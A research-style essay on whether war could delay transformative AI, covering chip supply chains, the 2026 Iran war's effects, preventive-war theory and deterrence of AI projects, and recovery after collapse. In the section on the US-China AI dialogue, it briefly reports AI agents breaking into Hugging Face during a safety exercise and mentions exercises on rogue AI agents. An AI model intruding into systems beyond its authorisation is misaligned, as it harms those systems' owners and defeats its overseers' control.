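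An AI processor also needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside it and feed it data. Two South Korean companies, Samsung and SK Hynix, make 80% of this memory, according to *How the Iran war could derail the AI boom*, a March 2026 column in The Straits Times. South Korean and Taiwanese factories import nearly all their fuel and many of their chemicals. Chipmakers also use helium to cool silicon wafers, the thin discs on which they make chips, and Qatar produces about a third of the world's helium.

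| Stage | Main suppliers | Share | How a war could interrupt it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Nvidia and other mostly American companies | Most AI processors | Little direct effect from a war in Asia |
| EUV machines | ASML, Netherlands | All | Loss of new machines and repairs, or remote shutdown |
| Manufacturing | TSMC, mostly in Taiwan | Over 90% of advanced chips | Bombing, blockade or power cuts |
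| Memory | Samsung and SK Hynix, South Korea | 80% of high-bandwidth memory | Loss of fuel or shipping, or a wider war |
| Helium | Qatar | About a third | Closed shipping lanes or damaged gas plants |
| Sulphur for cleaning and etching | Shipped through the Strait of Hormuz | About half of seaborne trade | Closed shipping lanes |
| Air freight | Cathay Pacific | About 30% of wafer transport | Closed airspace or airports |

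A shortage at one stage of production can make the output of the other stages unusable, since a processor can't work without memory. But buyers can replace some suppliers much more easily than others. Helium from the United States works as well as helium from Qatar, while no other company could take over most of TSMC's orders.

Running the finished chips takes electricity. Transformer's *How the Iran war might affect the AI industry* puts energy at 2% to 6% of the cost of developing a model, so doubling the price of energy would raise that cost by 6% at most. The Straits Times column says electricity makes up about half of a data centre's operating expenses, but those expenses don't include the cost of buying the chips.

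Funding is a more serious weakness. AI companies borrow heavily and rely on investors who expect large future profits. A war that pushed up inflation and interest rates could make it harder for them to pay for new data centres, even if every chip factory kept working.

### Factories outside Taiwan

TSMC plans to build about seven in ten of its new plants in Taiwan. It told investors in October 2026 that it would build 13 plants for advanced chips and packaging there over the next few years, and five or six overseas (张, 2026, *台积电法说会*). The company has finished constructing its second factory in Arizona and expects volume production there in the third quarter of 2027, earlier than planned. It is also considering a site in Texas.

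TSMC's factories in Arizona do not yet make the United States self-sufficient in AI chips. In October 2025, Nvidia announced that TSMC had produced the first wafer for its Blackwell chips there, but TSMC still had to send such wafers to Taiwan for advanced packaging, the step that joins processors to their memory. A year later, the market analyst Zavier Wong said that every leading AI chip still went through TSMC's factories, according to The Straits Times' *Taiwan chip giant TSMC says net profit hit record in third quarter* (2026).

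Replacing the Taiwanese factories after a war would take years. TSMC started building its first Arizona factory in 2021 and began volume production at the end of 2024, with help from experienced engineers in Taiwan. ASML sells only about fifty EUV machines a year, so several companies rebuilding at once would have to wait for them. Samsung and Intel also make advanced chips outside Taiwan, but a chip designer that moves to another company's manufacturing process has to redo much of the design.

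Chipmakers also keep few factories in reserve. Kumar (2026), in *The Endless Chip War*, explains that demand for chips rises and falls in cycles, so manufacturers are reluctant to build factories that might stand empty. The industry had shortages during the personal-computer boom of 1994–95, after the 2011 earthquake in Japan and during COVID-19. In 2000, a poor forecast by Intel was enough to cause a shortage.

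### Estimates of a blockade or invasion

In January 2024 Bloomberg Economics estimated the cost of a war over Taiwan that drew in the United States. It assumed the war would stop Taiwan's chip production, disrupt shipping, cut much of the trade between China and the American side, and shock financial markets. It also estimated the cost of a Chinese blockade without a full war.

| First-year loss of output | War | Blockade |
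|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | 40% | 12% |
| China | 17% | 9% |
| United States | 7% | 3% |
| World | 10% | 5% |

The world economy shrank by about 3% in 2020, so even the blockade would hurt the economy more than the first year of COVID-19 did. The American loss, however, is below the 10% threshold that Barro and Ursúa used to define an economic crisis. A country that had lost 7% of its output could still afford a large AI programme, though it might have few chips to buy. The estimates depend heavily on how far governments cut trade, which they would decide during the war.

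In 2023 the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), an American think tank, published the results of 24 runs of a war game about a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. The United States, Taiwan and Japan usually defeated the invasion but lost dozens of ships and hundreds of aircraft, and Taiwan was left without electricity and basic services. A successful defence might therefore preserve Taiwan's independence but not its chip production.

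A blockade could stop Taiwan's chip factories without anyone bombing them. In 26 war games about a blockade, published by CSIS in 2025, Taiwan's natural gas ran out after about ten days, its coal after seven weeks and its oil after twenty weeks. The Straits Times column gives a similar figure for gas reserves, about 11 days. Gas produces more than 40% of the island's electricity. TSMC uses roughly a tenth of the total, so the government could keep the chip factories running for longer by cutting power to homes and other industries. But the factories would still need to import chemicals and spare parts, and to export their chips.

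### If deliveries of new chips stopped

Neither Bloomberg nor CSIS estimated what would happen to AI. Data centres outside the war zone would keep running, so the world's AI compute would stop growing rather than disappear. Developers could also keep improving their algorithms to get more from the same chips.

Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in January 2026 that the world's AI compute was doubling about every seven months. In 2024, Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance in language models was halving about every eight months. At these rates, the amount of compute and the efficiency of algorithms each roughly triple every year, so effective compute, which is the product of the two, grows about ninefold in a normal year.

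Suppose a war stops all new chips for three years. Effective compute would normally grow ninefold a year, or 729-fold over the three years. With better algorithms alone, it would grow threefold a year, or 27-fold. Normal growth would achieve that in a year and a half, so the war would set developers back by the other year and a half.

| Over three years | Growth in compute | Growth in efficiency | Growth in effective compute | Progress lost |
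|---|---|---|---|---|
| No war | 27-fold | 27-fold | 729-fold | None |
| A tenth of the previous year's supply continues | 1.2-fold | 27-fold | 32-fold | 1.4 years |
| No new chips | None | 27-fold | 27-fold | 1.5 years |
| No new chips, algorithms improve at half speed | None | 5.2-fold | 5.2-fold | 2.25 years |
| The same, and a tenth of chips fail each year | Falls by 27% | 5.2-fold | 3.8-fold | 2.4 years |

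The slower cases may be more realistic, because researchers need compute to test new algorithms. Hans Gundlach and colleagues also argued in 2025 that most past efficiency gains came from methods that work better at larger scale. If they are right, algorithms would improve more slowly once compute stopped growing.

Companies could partly make up for a shortage of new chips by using their existing ones differently. A developer that used a quarter of its compute for research and the rest to serve customers could triple its research compute by reversing those shares. This would replace about one year of normal growth, but the company could do it only once and would lose most of its sales. A government could also pool several companies' chips, which would help the project it favoured and stop the others.

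The total delay would be longer than the table suggests, because new factories would start at a low level of production, but the loss of Taiwan alone still looks more like a severe slowdown than a halt. If transformative AI was two years away when deliveries stopped, it would instead take about three and a half years in the simplest case. A delay that short is a reason to doubt Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's assumption that three in four severe wars would delay transformative AI until after 2043.

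The calculation leaves out damage to power grids and companies in the countries where the data centres are. It also assumes that more effective compute leads steadily to transformative AI, which would be wrong if transformative AI also requires some basic idea that researchers haven't found yet.

### The closing of the Strait of Hormuz

A war in 2026 tested several parts of the supply chain. On 28 February the United States and Israel began an air war against Iran, and Iran closed most of the Strait of Hormuz to shipping. The strait had carried about a fifth of the world's liquefied natural gas (LNG) and a quarter of its seaborne oil. The price of oil peaked at $126 a barrel.

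Qatar stopped production at Ras Laffan, the world's largest LNG plant, on 2 March after drone strikes. Helium is a by-product of natural gas, so the shutdown also cut off about a third of the world's helium supply. Iranian drones also hit Amazon's data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. This was the first confirmed military attack on data centres, according to *West Asia war has exposed the fragility of our trillion-dollar AI investment*, an Indian Express article by the researchers Shobhankita Reddy and Bharath Reddy.

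The disruption has eased but not ended. The United States and Iran agreed a ceasefire in April and an interim deal in June. QatarEnergy, the state gas company, then told buyers that it could reach half its capacity within a month of the strait fully reopening and 80% a month later, according to Semafor's *Qatar eyes return of gas exports*. But the strait did not fully reopen. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Strait of Hormuz Traffic Faced a Long Road to Recovery* reported that the ceasefire was close to collapse by 8 July. Iran continued to attack ships into October.

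Oil exports recovered faster than gas exports, partly because some oil could leave by other routes. By mid-October, total Middle Eastern oil exports were above their pre-war level, though less oil than before was passing through the strait. On 24 November, while the American navy was still blockading Iranian ports, President Trump claimed that the strait was carrying more oil than before the war, according to Shafaq News' *Trump says Hormuz oil shipments exceed prewar levels* (2026).

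Qatar exported 18 LNG cargoes in the first six months of the war, compared with 509 in the same months a year earlier, according to Business Today's *LNG traffic through Hormuz returns, but remains 80% below pre war levels* (2026). Strikes had damaged two of its 14 production units, which made up about 17% of its capacity and could take three years to repair. The other 12 could restart within weeks if ships could pass safely. By mid-November Iran and Oman had agreed the outline of a new shipping corridor, but it was not yet in force, according to Gulf News' *Iran, Oman move closer to Hormuz shipping 'deal'* (2026).

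### What commentators expected

Marko Papic, a strategist at BCA Research, gave the most specific warning. He told the Straits Times columnist that the warring countries had until about mid-April to start reopening the strait, or supply chains would break for the first time since COVID-19. He predicted severe damage to chip production. The columnist warned that chip prices would rise, that production could eventually stop, and that technology companies' high share prices would collapse.

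Transformer was more cautious. South Korea reportedly had enough helium to last until June, and Taiwan said it had enough for the moment, so chipmakers would run short only if the disruption outlasted the stockpiles. Transformer considered the financial effects more dangerous, because higher interest rates could make it harder for AI companies to borrow cheaply, and Gulf investment funds might keep more of their money at home.

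Reddy and Reddy thought a helium crisis was unlikely because chipmakers could afford to outbid other buyers. They worried more about energy prices. They also pointed out that memory chips were already scarce before the war, because manufacturers had moved production from ordinary memory to the more profitable kind used in AI.

### What happened to chips and investment

The strait stayed mostly closed past mid-April, but chip production kept growing. The table compares results from late 2026 with figures from before the war or early in it.

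| Measure | Earlier figure | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC's quarterly revenue | $33.1 billion (July–September 2025) | $46.7 billion (July–September 2026) |
| TSMC's forecast of revenue growth in 2026 | Close to 30% (January) | About 44% (October) |
| TSMC's planned investment in 2026 | $52–56 billion (January) | $60–64 billion (October) |
| Nvidia's quarterly revenue | $57 billion (to October 2025) | $115.8 billion (to October 2026) |
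| Nvidia's commitments to buy supplies and capacity | $119 billion (end of April) | $390 billion (end of October) |

TSMC did much better than it had forecast in January, before the war. That forecast is the most useful comparison, because growth in a booming industry might hide a large loss caused by the war. TSMC's prices rise by far less than 41% a year, so most of its revenue growth must have come from making more chips or more advanced ones.

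The share of TSMC's revenue left after production costs fell from 67.7% in the second quarter to 66.4% in the third. TSMC blamed this mainly on the cost of starting a new manufacturing process, according to Market Business News' *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%*. Expensive energy and helium probably also raised its costs, but not enough to threaten production.

Nvidia's data-centre sales rose 110% to $107.6 billion, as Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026) reported. Sales lag behind production because a chip takes months to make and package, so some of the chips Nvidia sold in the autumn may have been made before helium stocks ran low. But the company forecast about $130 billion in total revenue for the next quarter, according to Mint's *Nvidia Q3 results FY27* (2026), so it evidently did not expect a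 shortage to reduce its sales.

Memory was the weakest part of the supply chain. Samsung forecast that its third-quarter operating profit would be more than 780% higher than a year earlier, a sign of how much buyers were paying. The shortage began before the war, so this figure doesn't show how much the war added to prices. The latest increase in Nvidia's purchase commitments came mainly from multiyear agreements to buy memory, which suggests that the company expects memory to remain scarce.

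Investors did not retreat either. According to a forecast in the March column, the largest American data-centre companies would spend $650 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026. After Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon reported their first-quarter results, Tom's Hardware put their planned investment at about $725 billion, although the two totals may not cover the same spending. TSMC's share price rose by nearly 60% between January and mid-October.

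Reddy and Reddy's forecast about helium came closest to what happened. Papic's deadline was wrong for chips, although the fuel crisis he feared did happen. The war may still have slowed AI, since chipmakers might have grown faster without it. The attacks on data centres may also have moved some future projects from the Gulf to other regions, but most AI compute was elsewhere.

### Why the loss of Taiwan would be different

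The Iran war reduced the supply of several inputs, but chipmakers could still buy what remained. They use only a minority of the world's helium, so when the war cut off a third of the supply, they could still get enough by outbidding other users. Taiwan had imported over a third of its LNG from the Middle East and replaced the lost cargoes with gas from elsewhere, but a Chinese blockade would stop tankers from every country.

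Money would help AI companies much less if Taiwan's own factories closed. High-performance computing, a category that includes AI, made up 68% of TSMC's revenue in the third quarter. Suppose AI companies had been using about that share of the world's advanced chips, and factories elsewhere could make a tenth of the previous total. Even if AI companies outbid all other buyers for that output, they would get only about 15% of their former supply.

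Stockpiles would not last long enough either. South Korean chipmakers reportedly had about six months of helium when the Iran war began, which gave traders time to find new sources, but new chip factories take several years to build. A company could store processors, but it has little reason to leave them unused when demand exceeds supply and newer chips are quickly getting better.

The Iran war left trade between the United States and China largely intact, and the successful response to the helium shortage relied on the rest of the supply chain continuing to work. A war over Taiwan could stop US-China trade and threaten shipping to South Korea and Japan, and AI companies might lose processors, memory and electrical equipment at the same time.

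The Iran war is most informative about a brief blockade. If Taiwan's chip factories closed for two months and reopened undamaged, customers could wait, and the effect on AI might be hard to see a few years later. An invasion that destroyed the factories would be much more like the rubber shortage of 1942.

### Scenarios in which war or depression slows AI

The scenario *An "Optimistic" 2027 Timeline* (Yitz, 2025) keeps most of the technical assumptions of *AI 2027* but changes the politics. In it, a trade war causes a second Great Depression in 2025, and most AI companies close or nearly close. In late 2026 China invades Taiwan, and TSMC's engineers destroy their factory to keep it from the invaders. The United States and China both start building replacements, which will take more than four years to finish.

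In the story, both countries keep releasing better models, and a Chinese system makes researchers about three times as productive. But neither country can train much larger models, and thousands of copies of one system think too much alike to replace thousands of researchers. By the end of 2027, efficiency gains are only halving the cost of compute each year, and progress has become very slow.

Using that rate in the earlier calculation, developers would make about a third of their normal progress. In four years without new chips, they would advance as far as they normally do in about fifteen months, a loss of roughly two and three-quarter years. This delay is longer than any in the table, mainly because Yitz expects the factories to stay closed longer.

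Yitz did not present the story as the most likely future, and its economic half has already proved wrong. The trade war of 2025 did not cause a depression, and AI investment rose instead of collapsing. A depression could still come later, but it would leave the existing chips in place. If a developer went bankrupt, its creditors could sell its chips to a richer company that would keep using them.

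Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, called the chip shortage "a plausible outcome" but complained that the story explains why superhuman AI doesn't arrive in 2027 without showing what happens in 2028 and 2029. Yitz introduces the story as a future without superhuman AI before the end of the decade, but even that would only be a delay. The new factories would open in the early 2030s, and the governments in the story want to resume the race. Only a treaty to limit chip production, which Yitz mentions as a hope, would keep AI from advancing after that.

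Another commenter described a scenario in which Taiwan's factories are destroyed and the United States and China both still build dangerously capable AI by 2030 or earlier. He assumed that the United States would produce no chips while China's output continued, and admitted that this was too simple. Vladimir Nesov questioned how much a war would matter for a different reason. Unless AI agents became reliable enough to attract more money, he expected growth in training compute to slow after 2027 even without a war, because a single training system would cost about $100 billion. A war would delay AI less if compute was already growing slowly.

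*AI 2027 versus World War 2027* describes a scenario in which a war over Taiwan follows those in Ukraine and Iran while they are still being fought. China gains control of the island, economic warfare ends the American AI boom, and Chinese companies lead the world in AI by 2030 or earlier. In this scenario the war determines which country is ahead but might not delay transformative AI by much. The scenario would require Chinese chipmakers to expand quickly even though they could not buy ASML's most advanced machines, and a captured TSMC factory would be of little use without those machines.

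One reader of that scenario expected a much longer interruption. If China and the United States stopped trading, the economic crisis could hurt AI in both countries, and attacks on each other's power grids would delay it significantly. Cyberattacks or electromagnetic weapons could disable the grids without a nuclear strike on a city. Chips already installed would then stop running as well, whereas the calculation covers only a halt in new deliveries. Even in peacetime, utilities can wait more than a year for a large replacement transformer, and after attacks on both grids many would be ordering at once.

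## Whether progress in AI makes war more likely

The rate of war over the past two centuries would be a misleading guide if the approach of transformative AI changes the risk. Governments may come to believe that whoever builds it first will dominate everyone else, which could make the last few years before it arrives much more dangerous than average. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders raised their estimate of severe war for this kind of reason. AI might also make war less likely, for example by helping leaders foresee what a war would cost them.

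### Why states fight when war is costly

Wars destroy lives and wealth, so both sides would gain by agreeing on the outcome without fighting. The political scientist James Fearon asked in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) why rational leaders often fail to do this. Suppose two countries dispute a prize worth 100, each has an even chance of winning a war for it, and each would lose 20 by fighting. War is then worth 50 − 20, or 30, to each country, so both would prefer any division that gives each more than 30.

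Private information can prevent such a deal. Governments know more about their own strength than their rivals do, and they have reason to exaggerate it to get better terms. If each country thinks it has an 80% chance of winning, each will refuse less than 60, and the prize is too small to satisfy both. Leaders might also fight over something they cannot divide, such as a throne, but Fearon found this less convincing because leaders can usually offer something else in compensation.

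He put more weight on commitment problems, in which both sides prefer a deal to war but one of them will later have reason to break it. This can lead to preventive war, an attack on a rival that is growing stronger. Suppose a country holds half of a prize worth 100 but expects its rival's new technology to cut its share to a tenth. If it waits, it will end up with 10. If it fights now, while the chances are still even, it can expect 30 after the costs of war. The rival could promise it 40 forever and keep 60, which would leave both better off than war. But once the rival is stronger, nobody can make it keep the promise.

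In Fearon's formal model, p₁ is the rising state's chance of winning a war now and p₂ is its higher chance in the next period. The cost of war to the declining state is c, measured against what the whole prize yields in one period. The number δ, between 0 and 1, is how much leaders value the next period compared with this one. If the declining state would still keep something in a later peace, it prefers to attack now, whatever its rival offers today, when:

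δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)²

A larger shift in power makes war more attractive to the declining state. If its leaders care a lot about the future, the losses from fighting matter surprisingly little, because a state that waits will lose almost as much anyway. Its rival, once stronger, can demand extra concessions in return for not fighting. The declining state may therefore attack even if it doesn't expect to be invaded, because it fears the peace terms it would have to accept later.

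Powell (2006) traced all of Fearon's commitment problems to large, rapid shifts in power. If power shifts slowly, the rising state can offset each small change with a concession as it happens. Fearon cites the historian A. J. P. Taylor, who thought every war between great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war.

### What rapid AI progress could change

AI might shift power faster than industrial growth ever has. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the online forum LessWrong, estimates that if only one country built superintelligence (AI far better than people at almost everything), it would have a more than 50% chance of gaining an advantage so large that no other country could constrain it. Other countries could then put little trust in its earlier promises, because nobody could punish it for breaking them. The essay gives no calculation for this estimate,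 and governments may not share its view.

A government's doubts about AI would reduce the temptation to attack. If the country in the example sees only a one-in-four chance that its share will fall from 50 to 10, waiting is worth 40 on average and fighting is worth 30. Attacking is the better choice only if the country thinks the fall is more likely than not. Those doubts may fade as AI improves, so the risk of war could rise late and quickly.

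AI also adds to private information. Satellites can photograph a data centre, but they can't show which algorithms it runs or how capable the resulting system is. Companies may also keep their best models to themselves for longer as the stakes rise.

If AI gave an advantage to whichever side attacked first, peace could become unstable even between equally strong countries. Suppose two countries dispute something worth 100, and each would win 75% of the time by striking first and 25% of the time by striking second. After subtracting 20 for each side's losses from fighting, a surprise attack is worth 55 to each, and no division of the 100 can give both that much. Fearon doubted that this alone causes many wars. European leaders greatly overrated the advantage of attacking first in 1914, but they had already lived at peace for years with the same weapons.

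Leaders may also behave less rationally than these models assume. They would have little time to understand each advance and no similar period in history to learn from. A dictator who expected AI to keep him in power without anyone's support might worry less about starting an unpopular war.

### Why preventive wars over technology are rare

Nuclear weapons make preventive war far more destructive. In the example, the declining country no longer gains from fighting if the war does it more than 40 in damage. If the damage exceeds 50, even losing the whole prize would be better than fighting, and a nuclear war would probably do far more damage than that.

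In the essay collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Fearon argues that AI is unlikely to free any country from the threat of nuclear retaliation. A government could not test a disarming attack in real conditions, and its rival would have many ways to protect some of its weapons. Even a country with a much stronger economy and army could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival, which limits how much the weaker side would have to give up. Karl Mueller points out in the same collection that leaders act on what they believe. A government that wrongly thought it was about to lose its ability to retaliate might attack anyway.

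Governments have considered preventive attacks on emerging nuclear powers more often than they have carried them out. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) notes that the philosopher Bertrand Russell proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. Neither attack happened. States have bombed nuclear programmes only in countries without nuclear weapons, including Iraq in 1981, Syria in 2007 and Iran in 2025. A preventive war over AI between the United States and China, which both have nuclear weapons, would have no close precedent.

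Burdette and Demelash's *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* examines the factors that push states towards preventive attack and applies them to AGI. In a revised version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, they judge the probability of war to be low in absolute terms. They think a state is more likely to attack to keep a monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from getting one. If they are right, the more likely kind of war would begin after one country had AGI. Such a war could still delay AI's effects on the world, but it could not stop AGI from being invented.

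Exercises give a little evidence about how officials might react. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes a series of exercises in which participants recommended how the US government should respond to the development of an AGI. Those who thought the first country to have AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would require bypassing the government's usual procedures. This fits Fearon's theory, but participants in an exercise don't face the consequences of a real war.

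### Deterrence by threatening AI projects

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect the threat of attack to deter countries from seeking a monopoly on superintelligence. A country that seeks one may lose control of the system, which would endanger everyone, or keep control and dominate everyone else. Its rivals have reason to disable the project in either case. Because a large AI project is hard to protect, a government should expect a bid for monopoly to fail, and so should not make one. Hendrycks and his coauthors call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and claim that it already describes the position of the leading AI powers.

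If Hendrycks and colleagues are right, international rivalry could lead to a stalemate that delays superintelligence without a war. The effect on transformative AI would depend on which projects governments tolerated. They might accept AI that automated most office work but threaten a project that automated AI research.

*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* objects to a world in which great powers enforce limits on AI by repeatedly threatening to attack each other. Carrying out such a threat even once could start a war. Suppose an attacker would lose only 5 by disabling a rival's project, but would run a 5% risk of causing a nuclear war in which it would lose another 500. Its expected loss is 30, less than the 40 it would lose by letting its share fall from 50 to 10. So a government might rationally attack. If governments did so once a decade, the risk of nuclear war from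 these attacks alone would be 0.5% a year, nearly as high as Clauset's historical rate for a war on the scale of the Second World War.

Deterrence also requires governments to recognise a dangerous project, and AI progress is much harder to measure than missiles are to count. Suppose a rival's project becomes dangerous in one year out of twenty. If spies detect 90% of dangerous projects but also raise a false alarm in 10% of harmless years, about two-thirds of their alarms will be false. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who also contributed to Kreps and colleagues' collection, explain that inspections would be difficult to negotiate because military and civilian AI are often the same, so inspectors would have to look into a country's military and commercial secrets.

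Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that the stalemate has to be maintained. They recommend that rivals make clear in advance which actions would provoke which responses, put large data centres far from cities, and allow enough inspection to distinguish a dangerous project from an ordinary AI service. But openness can backfire if a government learns that its rival is further ahead than expected.

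The theory also assumes that the weaker country expects to lose almost everything. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* lists this among the premises that need examining, and notes that private companies make many of the important decisions in the United States. A government could threaten a rival state and still fail to influence the companies developing the AI.

In *The AGI Rideout Strategy*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose that the United States make itself harder to harm instead of trying to win the race or slow it down. In the earlier example, if defences meant that the declining country's share would fall only to 35, that country would do better to wait than to fight for 30, and neither side would have to trust the other's promises.

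### Whether rivalry or speed could make the world safer

African Futures and Innovation's *Why AI rivalry may actually make the world safer* argues that a close race is safer than a large lead. It estimates that China is about seven months behind the United States and treats this gap as parity. The United States used nuclear weapons only while no other country had them, and it later negotiated limits with the Soviet Union when the two were roughly equal. Fearon's theory partly supports this argument, because the balance of power between two countries shifts little when they advance together.

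But a seven-month gap might grow. If AI doubled the speed of AI research in the leading country first, that country would make fourteen months of ordinary progress in seven months. The Cold War is also a mixed precedent, since the Cuban missile crisis happened after both sides had nuclear weapons.

Sarah Kreps thinks the greatest danger comes from a long period in which nobody knows how close anyone is to AGI. If development is quick, and open enough for rivals to follow its progress, they have fewer chances to misjudge each other. AGI might then help governments predict how a crisis would unfold. But she assumed AGI was 15 to 30 years away, and a faster race may give companies and governments more reason for secrecy. Miles Brundage, who expects AI to do almost all computer-based work better and more cheaply than people by the end of 2027, argues that speed is destabilising because competitors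 cut corners on safety and security.

Both views could be right, because a faster transition can raise the yearly risk of war while lowering the total risk. For example, a two-year transition with a 3% yearly risk has a total risk of about 6%, while a fifteen-year transition with a 1.5% yearly risk has a total risk of about 20%.

### The American and Chinese dialogue

In September 2026, during Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI (2026)* quotes both governments' statements. The main difference between them is that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence". The next exchange was due in November.

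Such a channel could stop a country from mistaking an accident for an attack. In July, nearly 700 AI agents built with OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise. If they had broken into a Chinese hospital or power company, Beijing might have suspected the American government. Participants in RAND's *Infinite Potential* exercise on a cyberattack by rogue AI agents found they needed to know who was responsible before they could shape an international response.

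Paul Triolo, an expert on Chinese technology policy, told VOA for *US, China plan AI incident channel* that for the channel to work, each government would first have to require its own companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on which incidents to report to each other.

The agreement does less to solve the commitment problem, because its published terms don't limit either country's AI or how either could use a lead. Fearon suggests that a rising state can sometimes avoid an attack by giving away some of what is making it stronger. For AI, that might mean sharing chips or advanced models. But VOA reports that President Trump does not want to share America's technological lead with China.

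Later statements have been positive but general. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent named possible topics, including AI agents that nobody can control and the spread of biological weapons capabilities. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reports that he said in November that the United States had begun the dialogue and the two countries were establishing the channel. He also expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. The dialogue is a modest reason to lower estimates of the risk of accidental war, but it hardly affects the risk of deliberate preventive war.

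### How much to adjust the yearly risk

The evidence for adjusting the probability of war to account for progress in AI is almost all theoretical. One of the few numbers is a researcher's guess, in Rethink Priorities' *Examining pathways through which narrow AI systems might increase the likelihood of nuclear war*, that AI less general than AGI makes nuclear war over the next thirty years about 30% more likely. The paper is a set of preliminary notes and does not cover a race to transformative AI.

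Uncertainty about how AI affects the risk of war is a reason to raise the estimate of that risk somewhat. If AI is equally likely to double the risk or halve it, the average risk rises by a quarter. If it is equally likely to multiply or divide the risk by ten, the average is about five times as high, but the evidence doesn't support such a wide range.

The table applies different adjustments to the earlier combined rate of halting disruptions, about 0.8% a year, which assumed that every war on the scale of the Second World War would halt AI development. Each adjustment changes only the part of the rate due to war, and only for the last six years before transformative AI is due.

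| Yearly risk of war near arrival | Chance of a halting disruption, AI due in 6 years | AI due in 24 years |
|---|---|---|
| Half the historical rate | 3% | 16% |
| Historical rate | 5% | 17% |
| Double | 8% | 20% |
| Five times | 17% | 28% |

A reasonable adjustment for progress in AI is to raise the estimated risk of war by somewhere between zero and 100%. Fearon's commitment problem is a serious reason to expect more danger, but governments have so far avoided preventive war against nuclear-armed rivals, and leaders may not believe in a decisive AI advantage until someone already has it. For the risk to increase fivefold, leaders would have to believe in that advantage earlier and think they could attack without causing a nuclear war.

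The cause of a war also affects how much it would delay AI. Countries fighting over territory might leave each other's data centres alone, but countries fighting to stop a rival's AI would have a strong reason to attack them. The earlier estimate that half of very large wars would halt AI development may therefore be too low for a war over AI.

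## Whether a halt in AI development could become permanent

If a war ruined the AI industries of the United States and China, people in another country or a later century could still resume the work. They would need a large enough population, knowledge, energy, industry, the skill to make advanced chips, and the desire to build AI. A halt would be permanent only if humanity lost one of these forever or died out before regaining it.

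### Whether enough people would survive

Luisa Rodriguez considered three hypothetical catastrophes in *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction (within decades)?* She assumed that each had caused the world's food, water, power and government systems to collapse, and judged how likely humanity would then be to die out within about a generation.

| Share of humanity killed | Survivors | Other damage | Extinction |
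|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 billion | None to buildings or climate | "Exceedingly unlikely" |
| 90% | 800 million | Major destruction and a nuclear winter | "Very unlikely" |
| 99.99% | 800,000 | Extensive destruction, a worse nuclear winter and biological weapons | "Fairly unlikely" |

Survivors could live at first on leftover food and supplies, and one to two billion people are already subsistence farmers. Rodriguez thinks the chance of extinction rises above 50% when the number of survivors falls below some point between 80,000 and 8,000.

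Rodriguez also expects survivors to be scattered. Suppose 8 million people survive in 800 groups of 10,000, and each group has a 99% chance of dying out. If their fates are independent, the chance that all die out is 0.99^800, or about 1 in 3,000. But the groups might share a danger, such as a disease that spreads between them. If there is a 5% chance of something that kills every group, the chance of extinction is at least 5%, however many groups there are. Rodriguez calls her analysis a first step, and spent only five to ten hours on how people would survive the first years without modern food, water and power.

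The population would also need time to recover. Rodriguez told Wiblin and Harris (2021), in *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all*, that humanity could recover from a 90% population loss in about 100 years at the fastest growth rate on record, 2.2% a year, or in about 240 years at a slower rate. Even the slower rate is almost 1% a year, which looks optimistic. The Black Death killed between a quarter and a half of Europeans, and *What If 99% of Humanity Vanished?* puts the recovery at two centuries. If half died, the population then grew by about 0.35% a year. At that rate, recovering from a 90% loss would take more than 650 years.

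Developing computing might not require a population of eight billion. When American physicists built the first transistor in 1947, the world's industrial countries had fewer than a billion people combined.

### Knowledge and practical skill

Rodriguez's best guess is that humanity would regain its present technology within a couple of thousand years at most. People took far longer to get from hunting and gathering to industry the first time, but survivors would know that farming machinery and electricity were possible and would have examples to copy. Books in hot, damp places might rot within years, but many in dry places would last for centuries, so she expects dozens or hundreds of the world's roughly 120,000 libraries to survive.

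A recovery of two thousand years is short compared with the time humans have already survived. If natural disasters wiped out a species like ours once every 100,000 years on average, the chance of such an extinction during the recovery would be about 2%. This figure may be too low because of the anthropic shadow.

The philosopher William MacAskill is also optimistic in his book *What We Owe the Future* (2022). *What If 99% of Humanity Vanished?*, a video script based on his chapter about collapse, considers a disaster that leaves 80 million people alive, about as many as lived in 2500 BC. The survivors would have machines, buildings and written knowledge that people in 2500 BC lacked. The script concludes that they would probably industrialise again, though it could take centuries. In a comment on it, Haydn Belfield, who had written a book chapter on the same subject, agreed that a collapse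 without recovery was unlikely but said nobody could rule it out.

Written instructions would help people rebuild. Lewis Dartnell wrote *The Knowledge* as a manual for rebuilding civilisation because people in rich countries no longer know the processes that keep them alive, as Stokes (2014) explains in a review of the book. But much technical skill is tacit, meaning that people learn it by practice and never fully write it down. For centuries, builders did not know how to make Roman concrete, even though structures built with it still stood around them. Rodriguez also mentions a Cold War case in which spies obtained a missile design that their own country could not reproduce.

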